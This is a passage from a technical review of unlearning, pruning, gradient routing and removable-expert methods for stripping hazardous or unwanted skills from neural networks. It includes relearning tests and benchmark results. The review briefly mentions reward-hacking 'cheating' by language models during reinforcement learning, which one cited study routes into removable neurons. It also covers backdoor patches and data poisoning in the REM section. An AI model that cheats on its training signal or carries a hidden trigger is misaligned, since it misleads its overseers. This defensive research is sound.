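The numerator measures how strongly the group's weights affect $L_{\text{uni}}$, the distance between the network's predictions on the forget set and an even guess over all classes. The denominator measures how strongly they affect the ordinary loss on the retain set, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A group with a high score matters more for the forget set than for the retain set. Pochinkov and Schoots earlier used a similar ratio based on activations, but only to choose which neurons to delete, without first training the network to depend on them less.

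It is probably important that the numerator uses the distance from guessing rather than the ordinary loss. The network was trained on the forgotten images and classifies them almost perfectly, so the gradient of the ordinary loss on them is close to zero. This is the weakness of attribution scores at a minimum. The gradient of $L_{\text{uni}}$ can still be large, because the network's confident predictions are far from guessing.

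Tai and colleagues then rescale the score to $S'_g=1+S_g/\text{median}(S)$, so that a typical group has a value of 2 and none falls below 1. The method uses the rescaled score in two of its three stages:

1. **Sparse training.** The network trains on the retain loss, the forget term and a weighted penalty, $\lambda\sum_g S'_g\,\gamma_g\|\theta_g\|_2^2$. The factor $\gamma_g$ is larger for less important groups and by the end ranges from 1 to 16.
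2. **Pruning.** An existing pruning method supplies an importance for each group, such as the sum of its squared weights. PruneForget divides this by $S'_g$ and removes the groups with the lowest results.
3. **Unlearning after pruning.** The smaller network trains on the retain loss and the forget term, with no penalty.

Suppose one group has an importance of 4 and a rescaled score of 4, while another has an importance of 2.5 and a rescaled score of 2. Ordinary pruning would remove the second group first because its importance is lower. PruneForget divides importance by rescaled score, which gives 1 for the first group and 1.25 for the second. It therefore removes the first group first, since the forget set depends on it more.

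Because the penalty squares the norms, it is a form of weight decay. It shrinks weights without setting them exactly to zero, so the pruning stage still has to remove neurons. But a typical score and the highest value of $\gamma_g$ together multiply the penalty by 32, which lowers the final norm of the slightly useful neuron in the one-number model from 0.57 to 0.02.

### Forgetting random images

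Tai and colleagues compared each method with a network retrained without the forgotten images and then pruned to the same size. They measured how far each method's accuracy was from this network's on the forgotten, retained and test images, and averaged the three gaps. The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, after forgetting a random half of the training images and removing half of the channels (the image network's counterpart of neurons) in every layer. SFRon is an existing gradient-based unlearning method.

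| Method | Error on forgotten images (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain, then prune | 7.60 | 92.20 | 0 |
| Prune with no unlearning objective | 6.06 | 93.01 | 0.78 |
| Unlearn with SFRon, then prune | 7.45 | 91.87 | 0.16 |
| Prune, then unlearn with SFRon | 12.99 | 88.79 | 3.19 |
| Sparsity-aware unlearning, then prune | 12.55 | 87.16 | 4.48 |
| PruneForget | 7.44 | 92.22 | 0.06 |

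PruneForget came closest to the retrained network and took about 10 minutes, compared with 25 minutes for retraining and pruning. But its error on the forgotten images was almost identical to that of unlearning with SFRon and then pruning, and its only advantage over that method was about a third of a point in test accuracy.

The differences are small because, even with no unlearning objective, the network was only 1.54 points from the retrained one on the forgotten images. The retained half of CIFAR-10 contains the same ten kinds of object as the forgotten half, so a network can recognise most of the forgotten images without having trained on them, and unlearning is supposed to preserve that skill.

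The sensitivity score did matter on this task. The average gap was 0.06 points with the full score and 1.09 with random scores. Giving every group the same score produced a gap of 0.73, hardly better than having no unlearning objective. Almost all the benefit came from finding groups that matter for the forgotten images. Leaving out the denominator, so that the score used only the forget set and ignored the retained images, increased the gap to just 0.07.

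That may be due to the task. When both sets are random samples of the same classes, they probably rely on much the same groups, which leaves little difference for the ratio to measure. The denominator ought to matter more when the skills differ, for instance by protecting a neuron that is used for Korean and needed for Python.

A separate experiment added the stages one at a time. Using the forget set only during sparse training reduced the gap from 0.78 to 0.41, using it in pruning as well reduced it to 0.34, and adding unlearning after pruning reduced it to 0.06. Updating the scores during sparse training gave a gap of 0.30, which was worse than calculating them once at the start.

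The method also needs careful tuning. With half the data to forget, the best setting took 80 training steps on retained images for every step of the forget term. Using 20 instead raised the gap to 0.70, which cancelled most of the benefit. Tai and colleagues chose the 80-step setting by trying several values and comparing the results with the retrained network. Somebody who needs unlearning because retraining is too expensive would not have that network.

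Heavy pruning can make the forget set unnecessary, or even harmful. When Tai and colleagues removed 70% of the channels and forgot half of the images, pruning without an unlearning objective left a gap of 0.08 from the retrained network, compared with 0.44 for PruneForget. Pruning alone already matched the retrained network's error on the forgotten images almost exactly, while PruneForget's error was too high.

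### Forgetting whole classes

A whole class is closer to a skill than a random set of images is. But on CIFAR-10, the networks forgot whole classes after pruning and further training, even without an unlearning objective. The error on the forgotten classes was 100% whether the task was to forget one class or five. The average gap for five classes was 0.07, the same as for PruneForget.

The likely reason is that this further training used only the retained classes. The paper does not state this explicitly, but the running times suggest it. The plain method took 989 seconds when the retained classes made up 90% of the data and 566 seconds when they made up 50%, nearly in proportion to the amount of retained data. Training on all ten classes would have taken about the same time in both cases, and would have been very unlikely to leave an error of 100%.

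So the plain method is close to the group lasso approach of Michaud and colleagues. It succeeded without a forget term, but a change in the last layer could account for the errors, as with Michaud and colleagues' classifier of even digits. Tai and colleagues report no relearning test, so their results don't show whether either method removed the ability to recognise the forgotten classes or only suppressed it.

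Pruning and further training alone, however, did little to make a large image generator forget. Tai and colleagues tried to remove single classes, such as golden retrievers, from DiT-XL/2, which has 675 million parameters. After they pruned 30% of the model and trained it further with no unlearning objective, a separate classifier still recognised the target class in 95.6% of the images generated for it. With PruneForget, the classifier never recognised it, and image quality on other classes was only slightly worse. A generator receives the class name as an input, so training on other classes need not change its images of golden retrievers, whereas a classifier has to choose between all the classes for every image.

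Unlearning with SFRon and then pruning failed on this generator too, with an error of only 6.6%. When SFRon came after pruning, the error was 100%, so the unlearning probably worked and the later training undid it. If that training used only the retained classes, it was an accidental relearning test, and it showed that SFRon had only suppressed the class. PruneForget turned off its forget term for the last tenth of training, and the class did not return. This result is encouraging, but the test was mild, and it is not evidence for the weighted penalty because the generator experiments skipped the sparse training stage.

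None of these experiments involved language. The nearest evidence for language comes from Pochinkov and Schoots, who used a simpler ratio to select neurons. Deleting those neurons from the largest OPT model raised perplexity on code 64-fold and doubled it on general text.

### LLM-Eraser and Un-pruning

LLM-Eraser is one of two earlier methods that combine unlearning and pruning without a weighted penalty. It was designed for language models and alternates between pruning components tied to the unwanted knowledge and unlearning with the components that remain. Tai and colleagues adapted it to images and found that it damaged the wanted skills. When the task was to forget half the CIFAR-10 images, its test accuracy was 81.6% and its average gap was 11.7 points. They also limited its training to keep the running times comparable, so these results are weak evidence of how well it works on language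 models.

Un-pruning addresses a privacy problem. If the forgotten data helped decide which weights to prune, the pattern of missing weights still carries that data's influence, and updating only the surviving weights can't change the pattern. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning*, therefore give the pruned weights new random values, run any unlearning method on the full network, and restore some of the weights that have become largest. After several rounds, they prune the network back to its original size.

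Their evidence for the problem is weaker than it looks. They pruned 60% of the weights in two copies of ResNet-18, one trained on all the data and the other retrained without 5% of it. The pruned weights overlapped by only about 58%. But if overlap means the share of one network's pruned weights that were also pruned in the other, two unrelated choices would overlap by 60% on average. Retraining from different starting weights could explain the difference even if the deleted data had no effect. Comparing two networks trained on the same data from different starting weights would show whether it does.

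### Learned masks

One can leave all the weights unchanged and learn which ones to switch off, instead of shrinking them. Each weight or neuron gets a gate that is either open or closed, and training adjusts only the gates. The natural penalty is the number of gates in a given state, known as an L0 penalty. Unlike the group lasso, this penalty doesn't depend on the size of the weights, so it doesn't shrink the ones that remain.

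A gate that can only be open or closed has no useful gradient. Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, get around this by giving weight $i$ an adjustable number $l_i$ and calculating

$$s_i=\sigma\!\left(\frac{l_i-\log(\log u_1/\log u_2)}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, $u_1$ and $u_2$ are random numbers between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ controls how sharp the choice is. Weight $i$ belongs to the part to be deleted if $s_i$ is above 0.5. The network runs with this yes-or-no choice, but the gradient calculation uses the smooth value $s_i$. The random numbers make training try different choices for weights whose role is still uncertain.

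They used this to find the weights that GPT-2 models need for small sets of facts, such as "a house is a building". Their objective has three kinds of term, each with its own strength:

- **Suppression** pulls the remaining network's predictions on the target facts towards an even guess over the whole vocabulary. This term has a minimum of zero, so it has no incentive to go beyond guessing.
- **Maintenance** keeps the remaining network's predictions close to the original ones, both on other facts and on general text.
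- **Sparsity** is the average of $\sigma(l_i)$, a smooth stand-in for the share of weights to delete.

The sparsity term keeps the deleted part small, so this method is suited to removing a small part of a general model. To extract a Python specialist, it would have to penalise the number of weights kept instead. The group lasso, by contrast, is meant to make the kept part small.

The table shows results for the smallest GPT-2 model, averaged over seven sets of facts. Before any deletion, perplexity was 162 on the target facts, 73 on other facts and 38 on general text. Only the upper half of the model's layers had gates.

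| Deleted | Share of gated weights | Change on target facts | Change on other facts | Change on general text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights chosen by mask | 1.4% | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Random weights | 1.4% | +24.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 |
| Neurons chosen by mask | 4.7% | +715.9 | +22.2 | +4.1 |
| Random neurons | 4.7% | +23.8 | +8.3 | +8.3 |

Masks over single weights separated the target facts from the rest very cleanly. Masks over whole neurons harmed knowledge of other facts more than deleting random neurons did. Bayazit and colleagues suggest that superposition may be the reason. This is a problem for narrowing, which depends on deleting whole neurons.

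The maintenance terms were essential. Without the term for preserving other facts, perplexity rose by 21,141 on the target facts and by 1,698 on the others, because the mask had learned to break every fact written in the same form. A forget set alone doesn't determine how far the forgetting should extend, so the retain set has to set that limit.

Masks over individual weights, trained from different random seeds to break the same facts, shared only 3–4% of their combined weights. Deleting the weights from three such masks together raised perplexity on those facts by 1,984, compared with an average of 379 for a single mask. Each mask therefore seems to select weights that are necessary for the facts, while leaving in place much of the mechanism that produces them.

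Bayazit and colleagues also tested whether training brought the knowledge back. They deleted the weights or neurons associated with facts that a set of common-sense questions relied on, then trained the model on other questions from the same benchmark. The intact model answered 37% to 49% of the affected questions correctly, depending on the training method. Deleting weights lowered accuracy by 14 points when only the model's output layer was retrained, but by 4 points when the whole network was. When neurons were deleted and the whole network was retrained, accuracy was slightly higher than in the intact model. The neuron masks had apparently only suppressed the knowledge, even though they had raised perplexity on the target facts more than the weight masks had.

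## Assigning skills to components by controlling which weights learn

A sparsity penalty encourages a network to hold a skill in few components, but the engineer finds out only after training which components those are and whether different skills use different ones. With gradient masking, the engineer decides this in advance by reserving some components for a skill and blocking chosen training data from updating chosen weights. For example, text about viruses might update only 64 neurons in each layer, even if the loss would fall faster when every neuron could learn from it.

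Michaud and colleagues tried to gather the wanted skill into components worth keeping and cut away the rest, whereas researchers using gradient masking mostly direct the *unwanted* skill into reserved components and keep everything else. Deleting the reserved components, called excision, should then remove the skill. Because the general network stays whole, researchers don't need to find every part that a wanted skill depends on, but somebody has to identify examples of the unwanted skill before the model learns it.

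### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the approach as a change to backpropagation, the procedure that finds every weight's gradient by working backwards from the loss. Suppose the output of unit $v$ feeds into several later units $u$. They calculate the gradient at $v$ as

$$\frac{\widetilde{\partial}L}{\widetilde{\partial}v}=\sum_{u}\alpha_{(v,u)}\,\frac{\widetilde{\partial}L}{\widetilde{\partial}u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v},$$

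where the tilde marks an altered gradient and the engineer chooses the numbers $\alpha$ separately for each training example. Setting them all to 1 gives ordinary backpropagation, and setting one to 0 blocks that route. The network makes its predictions in the usual way, so the masks affect only what it learns from them.

Expand, Route, Ablate is a procedure for removing a skill from a network. It first adds neurons with random weights to some of the network's layers, then trains the network from scratch. On selected words in the unwanted examples, it lowers the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, sometimes below zero, so that the added neurons do most of the learning. Finally, it ablates (deletes) the added neurons and trains the network briefly on wanted data to repair the damage.

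In the main test, a model with 28 million parameters learned from children's stories. The unwanted stories, a fifth of the data, were those that mentioned forests, trees or woodland. When every unwanted story was labelled, filtering worked better than routing. A filtered model, trained from scratch without those stories, was the hardest to retrain on 64 of them. Cloud and colleagues found that routing was no more robust than the unlearning method RMU once they allowed for the general damage routing caused. When they hid some of the labels and treated the unlabelled stories as wanted, routing beat filtering both before and after retraining, though performance on the wanted stories got worse in proportion to the amount of data routed.

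The results were less clear-cut in a model with 0.7 billion parameters, where Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on general web text, so deletion alone did not selectively damage virology. Selective damage appeared only after 32 steps of repair on general text and some retraining on two virology examples. The loss was then still 0.18 higher on virology text and 0.03 higher on general text. The virology increase was almost the same (0.17) when the 20 tokens were left out of the measurement, so the model had also become worse at predicting other words in virology text.

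Routing can even give meaning to a single dimension of the residual stream, whereas ordinary training gives no dimension a special status. Cloud and colleagues routed the gradients for the word "California" to one dimension in the middle layers of a 303-million-parameter model. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", even though they had not routed the gradients for those tokens.

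One experiment combined routing with a sparsity penalty. A small network was trained to compress images of handwritten digits into a code of 32 numbers and reconstruct the images from it. The digits 0–4 could update only the first half of the code and 5–9 only the second half, and a penalty on the sum of the code's absolute values discouraged the network from storing anything twice. A separate decoder given only the second half could reconstruct 5–9 but produced nearly the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4. Filtering the training data could not have achieved this, because a network trained on only half of the digits also reconstructs the other half well.

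### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). In every layer of a language model, they assign a few neurons and an attention head to the unwanted skill, and they treat three kinds of training data differently.

| Training data | Weights used to predict | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | All | Only the assigned weights |
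| Labelled as wanted | All but the assigned weights, which are set to zero | All but the assigned weights |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The first rule stops labelled examples of the unwanted skill from updating the weights that will remain. The second trains the model to work without the assigned weights, so that removing them disrupts it less. The third lets the model learn from text that no classifier can label with confidence, which in practice is most of the data.

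Cloud and colleagues blocked the gradient at a neuron's output. Backpropagation reaches the neuron's out-weights before that point, so they still learned from unwanted text. The block also cut off the signal to earlier layers, which distorted the gradients of weights that were supposed to learn. Shilov and colleagues instead calculate all the gradients normally and then set those of the protected weights to zero. When they tested both versions on Wikipedia, Cloud and colleagues' version finished training with losses that a model trained on filtered data had reached after about 20% of its training.

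In the Wikipedia test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of text, with biology as the unwanted subject. Wikipedia's topic classifier labelled the articles, and biology made up 3.7% of the tokens. They assigned biology one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer. They marked a random tenth of the other articles as wanted and left the rest unlabelled. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles (weak filtering) and another without the articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment (strict filtering).

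After SGTM, a model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn biology to the level of an ordinary model. That was as many as after strict filtering and far more than the 13 million needed after RMU. By this measure, SGTM removed biology about as thoroughly as leaving it out of training would have.

Some of that resistance could come from the SGTM model being slightly worse overall. To check, Shilov and colleagues compared it with earlier checkpoints of the filtered models that were no better on general subjects. The SGTM model took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered checkpoint. However, its loss fell faster at first, so excision had probably suppressed part of the knowledge rather than removed it.

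The penalty is how much less compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. A penalty of 38%, for example, means that an ordinary model would need 38% less compute. A negative penalty means that the model did better than the ordinary one.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 6% |
| Weak filtering | 95% | 7% | −10% |
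| Strict filtering | 96% | 67% | −15% |

SGTM's 6% penalty on general subjects (5% in some calculations) understates what a developer would lose by using it instead of filtering. The filtered models were trained on other subjects in the time saved on biology, so they did better on general subjects than the ordinary model. In return, SGTM damaged biology the most, and it damaged neighbouring subjects less than strict filtering did, though much more than weak filtering.

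### Absorption

The argument for routing unwanted data depends on the labels being incomplete, since otherwise it seems simpler to discard the data. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Filtering with it removed more than 8% of the training data. A classifier that flagged fewer documents would remove less of the useful text but miss more of the hazardous text.

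Models tend to learn unlabelled examples of the unwanted skill in the assigned weights anyway, which Cloud and colleagues call absorption. They propose that labelled examples build features in the assigned weights that are useful for the skill in general, and that these features then help the model predict unlabelled examples of the same skill. This would leave little error to correct, so training would do less to build the skill in other weights.

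The size of the error matters because a correct token predicted with probability $p$ produces a gradient of size $1-p$. For example, the classifier might miss a Spanish story when the model is supposed to forget Spanish. If the assigned weights have already learned Spanish and $p$ is 0.9, the gradient has size 0.1. In a model trained on filtered data, no weights have learned Spanish, so $p$ might be 0.05 and the gradient 0.95, and all of that correction goes to weights that the developer will keep.

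Absorption can happen only if the assigned weights are active on unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues compared their method with DEMix, which gives each kind of data its own expert and runs only one expert at a time. Unlabelled forest stories went through the expert for wanted stories, so the forest expert could not help predict them. Deleting the forest expert then removed the skill only when every forest story had a label.

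Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption directly in a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted skill. After training, they ran new stories through the model without masks and compared the gradients, scaled by the size of the weights. The gradients from Spanish stories fell mainly on the Spanish weights, as the theory predicts. But in the other weights, the gradients from Spanish were only slightly smaller than those from English. Those weights still learn little Spanish, so Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size, but this part of the explanation is still missing.

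### Leakage

Absorption is incomplete, so some of the unwanted skill ends up in the weights that remain. Shilov and colleagues call this leakage and measure it in tokens. They first train ordinary models on all the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish, which shows how much Spanish text produces a given loss. Then they take an SGTM model after excision and look up how much Spanish an ordinary model would need in order to do as well. Leakage is that amount divided by the amount of unlabelled Spanish the SGTM model trained on:

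$$\text{leakage}=\frac{\text{Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs for the same loss}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens in SGTM training}}.$$

In one run the classifier missed a fifth of the Spanish stories, or 144 million tokens. After excision the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so leakage was about 0.007. For filtering, leakage is 1 by definition, because the model trains normally on whatever the filter misses.

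Leakage fell steadily as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. In the largest model, it stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when the classifier missed at most 40% of the Spanish. This is encouraging because filtering seems to get harder with scale. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning which found that influencing a model took a roughly constant number of bad documents as models grew, so a larger model trained on more data would need a more accurate filter.

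The models tested span an eightfold range of sizes that ends at 64 million parameters, which gives little evidence about models thousands of times larger. English and Spanish also use mostly different words, which must make them easier to separate than biology and medicine. And excision can make a model give absurdly low probabilities to words it could still predict after a slight adjustment. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other experiments by retraining a single number for each token in the vocabulary, but not when measuring leakage, so the true leakage may be higher.

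Absorption can also capture knowledge that the developer wants to keep. The dimension for California also came to represent Oregon and Texas, so deleting it could damage what the model knows about them. Something similar may explain part of SGTM's 38% penalty on medicine, chemistry and the environment, although a model that has lost its knowledge of biology should be somewhat worse at medicine anyway.

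### GRAM and the isolation dial

A hospital and a public chatbot may need different skills from the same model. Filtering can provide this only by training a separate model for each combination of skills. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM, which produce all the combinations in one training run. Each feed-forward layer has a large core and one small module for every sensitive domain, and its output is

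$$h_{\text{out}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}).$$

$E_1$ is the core, which is always on ($m_1=1$). The others are the modules, and each $m_i$ is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. With four modules there are 16 possible models.

When the training text comes from virology, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the text, but the core learns from it only with probability $p_{\text{as}}$, which the developer chooses. At $p_{\text{as}}=0$ the core learns from no labelled virology text, and at $p_{\text{as}}=1$ it learns from all of it. When the text is general, the core always learns from it. With another probability, a random module is switched on to learn alongside the core, so that the core learns to work both with and without modules.

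Roland and colleagues measure performance by a compute ratio, which is the fraction of its training that an ordinary model of the same size, trained on all the data, needs to reach the tested model's loss. A ratio of 1 means the tested model matches the finished ordinary model, and 0.5 means it matches the ordinary model halfway through training. The next table shows how performance changed when they moved $p_{\text{as}}$ from one extreme to the other in a model with 26 million parameters, trained on children's stories with four story topics in modules.

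| | $p_{\text{as}}=0$ | $p_{\text{as}}=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| General stories | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Topic with its module on | 0.88 | 1.04 |
| Topic with its module off | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Module off, after fine-tuning on the topic | 0.78 | 0.97 |

The more the core learns from the special topics, the better the model performs on everything, including the topic it is supposed to lack. At $p_{\text{as}}=1$, a little fine-tuning almost fully restores performance on the missing topic, so excision achieves little. Roland and colleagues recommend values of 0.3 to 0.5.

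SGTM involves the same choice. The Wikipedia model trained with its default form was poor at biology even before excision, with a compute penalty of 85%, because so few weights could learn the subject. When Shilov and colleagues enlarged the assigned part and let biology update some of the shared weights, the penalty fell to 30%, but excision removed less. Developers who only want to remove biology can ignore the penalty, but it matters if they also want to offer the full model to vetted researchers.

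### GRAM on realistic data

In the main GRAM experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. The four special domains were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each supplied about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the data. The researchers compared GRAM with filtering and two other methods. One trains a model on filtered data, freezes it and then adds a LoRA adapter, a small removable set of extra weights, for each domain. The other, MaxEnt, is a conventional unlearning method that makes a finished model's predictions on the unwanted text as uncertain as possible.

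Roland and colleagues tested how well the removal held by fine-tuning each model on about half a million tokens from each missing domain. They report these compute ratios, averaged over five choices of which domains to keep.

| Method | General text | Kept domains | Removed domains | Removed, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (five models) | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM (one model) | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
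| Filtering plus LoRA | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

MaxEnt looked best before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning showed that it had mostly suppressed the skills rather than removed them. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering, with about a fifth of the total training compute. GRAM's higher score on the kept domains is hard to interpret because training sampled the special domains at three or four times their share of the data.

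LoRA did slightly better than GRAM on three of the four measures. A developer with complete labels could therefore train an ordinary model on filtered data and add the sensitive knowledge later, without masking any gradients. GRAM was better at combining domains. Switching on all four GRAM modules lowered the virology score from 0.99 to 0.95, whereas switching on all four LoRA adapters lowered it from 0.95 to 0.78.

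An average ratio of 0.54 also means that the model without its module predicts the removed domain as well as an ordinary model just over halfway through training, so it is not ignorant of that domain. The ratio varied widely between domains. With only the virology module on, it was 0.07 for Lisp, 0.65 for nuclear physics and 0.76 for cybersecurity. Lisp has its own syntax, which the general data did not include, whereas a paper on network security is mostly English and ordinary computer science. Masking on the security papers cannot remove those from the core.

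GRAM's strongest result came from a 400-million-parameter model trained with half of the labels removed. Roland and colleagues trained GRAM on the unlabelled text with every module switched on, while the other methods had to treat it as general text. The ratio on the removed domains was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA, as absorption would predict. After fine-tuning, GRAM's ratio rose to 0.76 while filtering stayed at 0.85, so GRAM lost more than half of its advantage. The labels were also removed at random, so every unlabelled document closely resembled some of the labelled ones. A real classifier is more likely to miss unusual documents, which absorption may handle worst. Roland and colleagues list such non-random errors among the questions for further study.

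### Scaling from 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven model sizes, increasing the data in proportion. The table gives the ratios on the removed domains when the model keeps only virology.

| Parameters | GRAM | GRAM, after fine-tuning | Filtering | Filtering, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.70 | 1.09 | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| 800 million | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
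| 5 billion | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.45 |

GRAM's results were close to those of filtering, and both methods removed more of the unwanted skills in larger models. In the smallest models neither effect lasted, since further training on half a million tokens per domain was enough for them to overtake the ordinary model. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model improves on virology mainly by learning general English, which it can get from any text, while a larger model already knows English, so more of its progress depends on virology papers.

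The apparent gain in robustness comes partly from the design of the test. The fine-tuning budget stayed at half a million tokens per domain while the training data grew about a hundredfold, so the simulated attacker had less data relative to training. The ratios also compare each model with an ordinary model of the same size, and the ordinary models improve with size. Roland and colleagues point out that the larger models are still better at the removed domains than the smaller ones. The results for the two largest sizes come from one run each. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM's score on virology itself jumped to 1.51, which they attribute to changing how they combined gradients without retuning the other settings.

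All of these results are losses on text. Roland and colleagues did not test whether removing the virology module makes a model less helpful with a practical task, and nobody knows whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Anthropic, which took part in the research, says in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that it has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models and may never do so.

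### The cost of deciding before pretraining

SGTM and GRAM both act during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. The developer has to choose the unwanted skills, label examples of them and reserve weights before pretraining begins. If a new danger is discovered later, no module contains it, and the developer has to start again or use another method. Somebody who downloads a pretrained model such as Llama-3.2-1B and wants to keep only its Python skills cannot use this form of gradient masking.

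Gradient masking would be of little use in the Python case, even to a developer training from scratch. Excision at best approximates a model that never trained on the removed data. Removing everything except Python would therefore at best approximate a small model trained on Python alone, and Michaud and colleagues found that training such a model directly is inefficient. Putting Python in a module and discarding the core would not help either, because the module learns to add to what the core already provides. DEMix has no shared core in its feed-forward layers, and in Roland and colleagues' test on children's stories, its separate experts had to learn basic language from very little text. Its ratio on the kept topics was 0.18, compared with 0.95 for GRAM. Gradient masking is suited to removing a few identifiable skills from a general model, whereas the group lasso is meant to keep the wanted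 skills and remove the rest.

This drawback is partly avoidable when the model has not yet learned the unwanted behaviour. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a trained language model and adds removable neurons before training it further with reinforcement learning. Much of the cheating that such training can encourage ends up in those neurons, even though the detector that labels cheating misses some kinds.

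A skill that the model already has is harder to redirect. REX is one attempt to do this, by adapting masking to language models that are already trained. An earlier attempt, *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025), dealt with image classifiers that had learned from corrupted data, such as pictures with wrong labels, where the developer has found only some of the bad examples.

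REM first adds new channels with random weights to the trained network. Training on the bad examples again would not move the corruption into these channels. Absorption works against the developer here, because the original weights already produce the wrong answers and leave no error for the new channels to reduce. REM therefore unlearns the known bad examples from the original weights. This also lowers the network's general accuracy, so REM then repairs the damage by training on all the data, including the bad examples that nobody has found. During this repair, every known bad example passes through the same subset of the new channels, while each of the other images has its own random subset. The shared subset becomes the easiest place for the network to relearn the corruption, and REM finally deletes all the new channels.

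Schoepf and colleagues tested this with 10% to 100% of the bad examples known and with three kinds of corruption. Their score was accuracy on clean images multiplied by accuracy on corrupted images, judged by their true labels. REM scored 73.4, compared with 48.5 for a network retrained from scratch without the known bad examples and 31.7 for the original network. Retraining scored lower than REM because the undiscovered bad examples were still in the data, and a handful can be enough to teach a regular pattern, such as a patch that triggers a particular wrong label. In one test with such a patch, the rate at which the original weights gave the attacker's label fell from 99% to about 10%, the rate expected from guessing, while the added channels took over the corrupted behaviour. Moving the response to a planted patch is a much narrower task than moving a language or a field of science, and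 correcting false labels does not require the network to lose any ability it was meant to have.

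## Moving knowledge into removable experts after pretraining

REX ("relocating into removable experts") adds new experts to a finished mixture-of-experts model, trains the model to depend on them for the unwanted knowledge, and then deletes them. Jin, Ma and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory tested REX on three open models with 26 to 35 billion parameters in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026). This is the largest test so far of an objective meant to localise skills in finished models.

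The unwanted knowledge was about biosecurity in one set of experiments and cybersecurity in another. Jin and colleagues measured it with WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge that Bair and colleagues also used. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. In *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), Li, Pan and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse, but a model with a high score may still be unable to put the facts together.

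### Routing in a mixture-of-experts model

The router in a mixture-of-experts layer is a matrix with one row per expert. Multiplying a row by a token's activations $x$ gives that expert's score for the token. The layer then runs only the $K$ experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs:

$$y=\sum_{i\in\text{TopK}}g_i(x)\,E_i(x).$$

Here $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and the routing weights $g_i$ come from the scores and add up to 1. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of the three models, has 40 layers, each with 256 such experts, of which eight are used per token. Every layer also has a shared expert that processes all tokens.

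Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) found in *RouterInterp* that experts are not divided up by subject, so deleting a few of these experts is unlikely to remove the biology and nothing else. For each expert in one layer of gpt-oss-20b, they identified the 20 input features that best predicted whether the router would pick it, then grouped the features by meaning. A single-subject expert's features would all fall into one group, while 20 random features would fall into about 16.6 groups. The average was 11.3, so an expert has some theme but serves many unrelated topics.

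Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering, much as features share dimensions in superposition. Second, training usually rewards the router for using all the experts evenly. If a batch of text covers only a few topics, the router has to spread each topic over many experts to do this.

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in three models that a small group of experts receives most of the routing weight in every domain. Deleting the experts that receive the most weight on biology text would therefore remove general-purpose ones.

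But routing does differ between subjects. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SEUF*, found that when DeepSeek-V2-Lite processed text on WMDP's subjects, six to nine of the 64 experts in each layer received most of the tokens. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, report that such experts may receive much less of the general text. The difference between an expert's rates of use on the subject's text and on general text is therefore a better guide than either rate alone.

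Routing also lets ordinary unlearning make a model worse at biology by sending biology text to the wrong experts, which leaves the knowledge intact in the right ones. Zhuang and colleagues observed this shift. It damaged general ability because the unlearning then changed experts that had little to do with biology. In one model, gradient ascent lowered a general benchmark score from 60% to 34%. Freezing the router did not help, because changes in one layer alter the input to the next layer's router.

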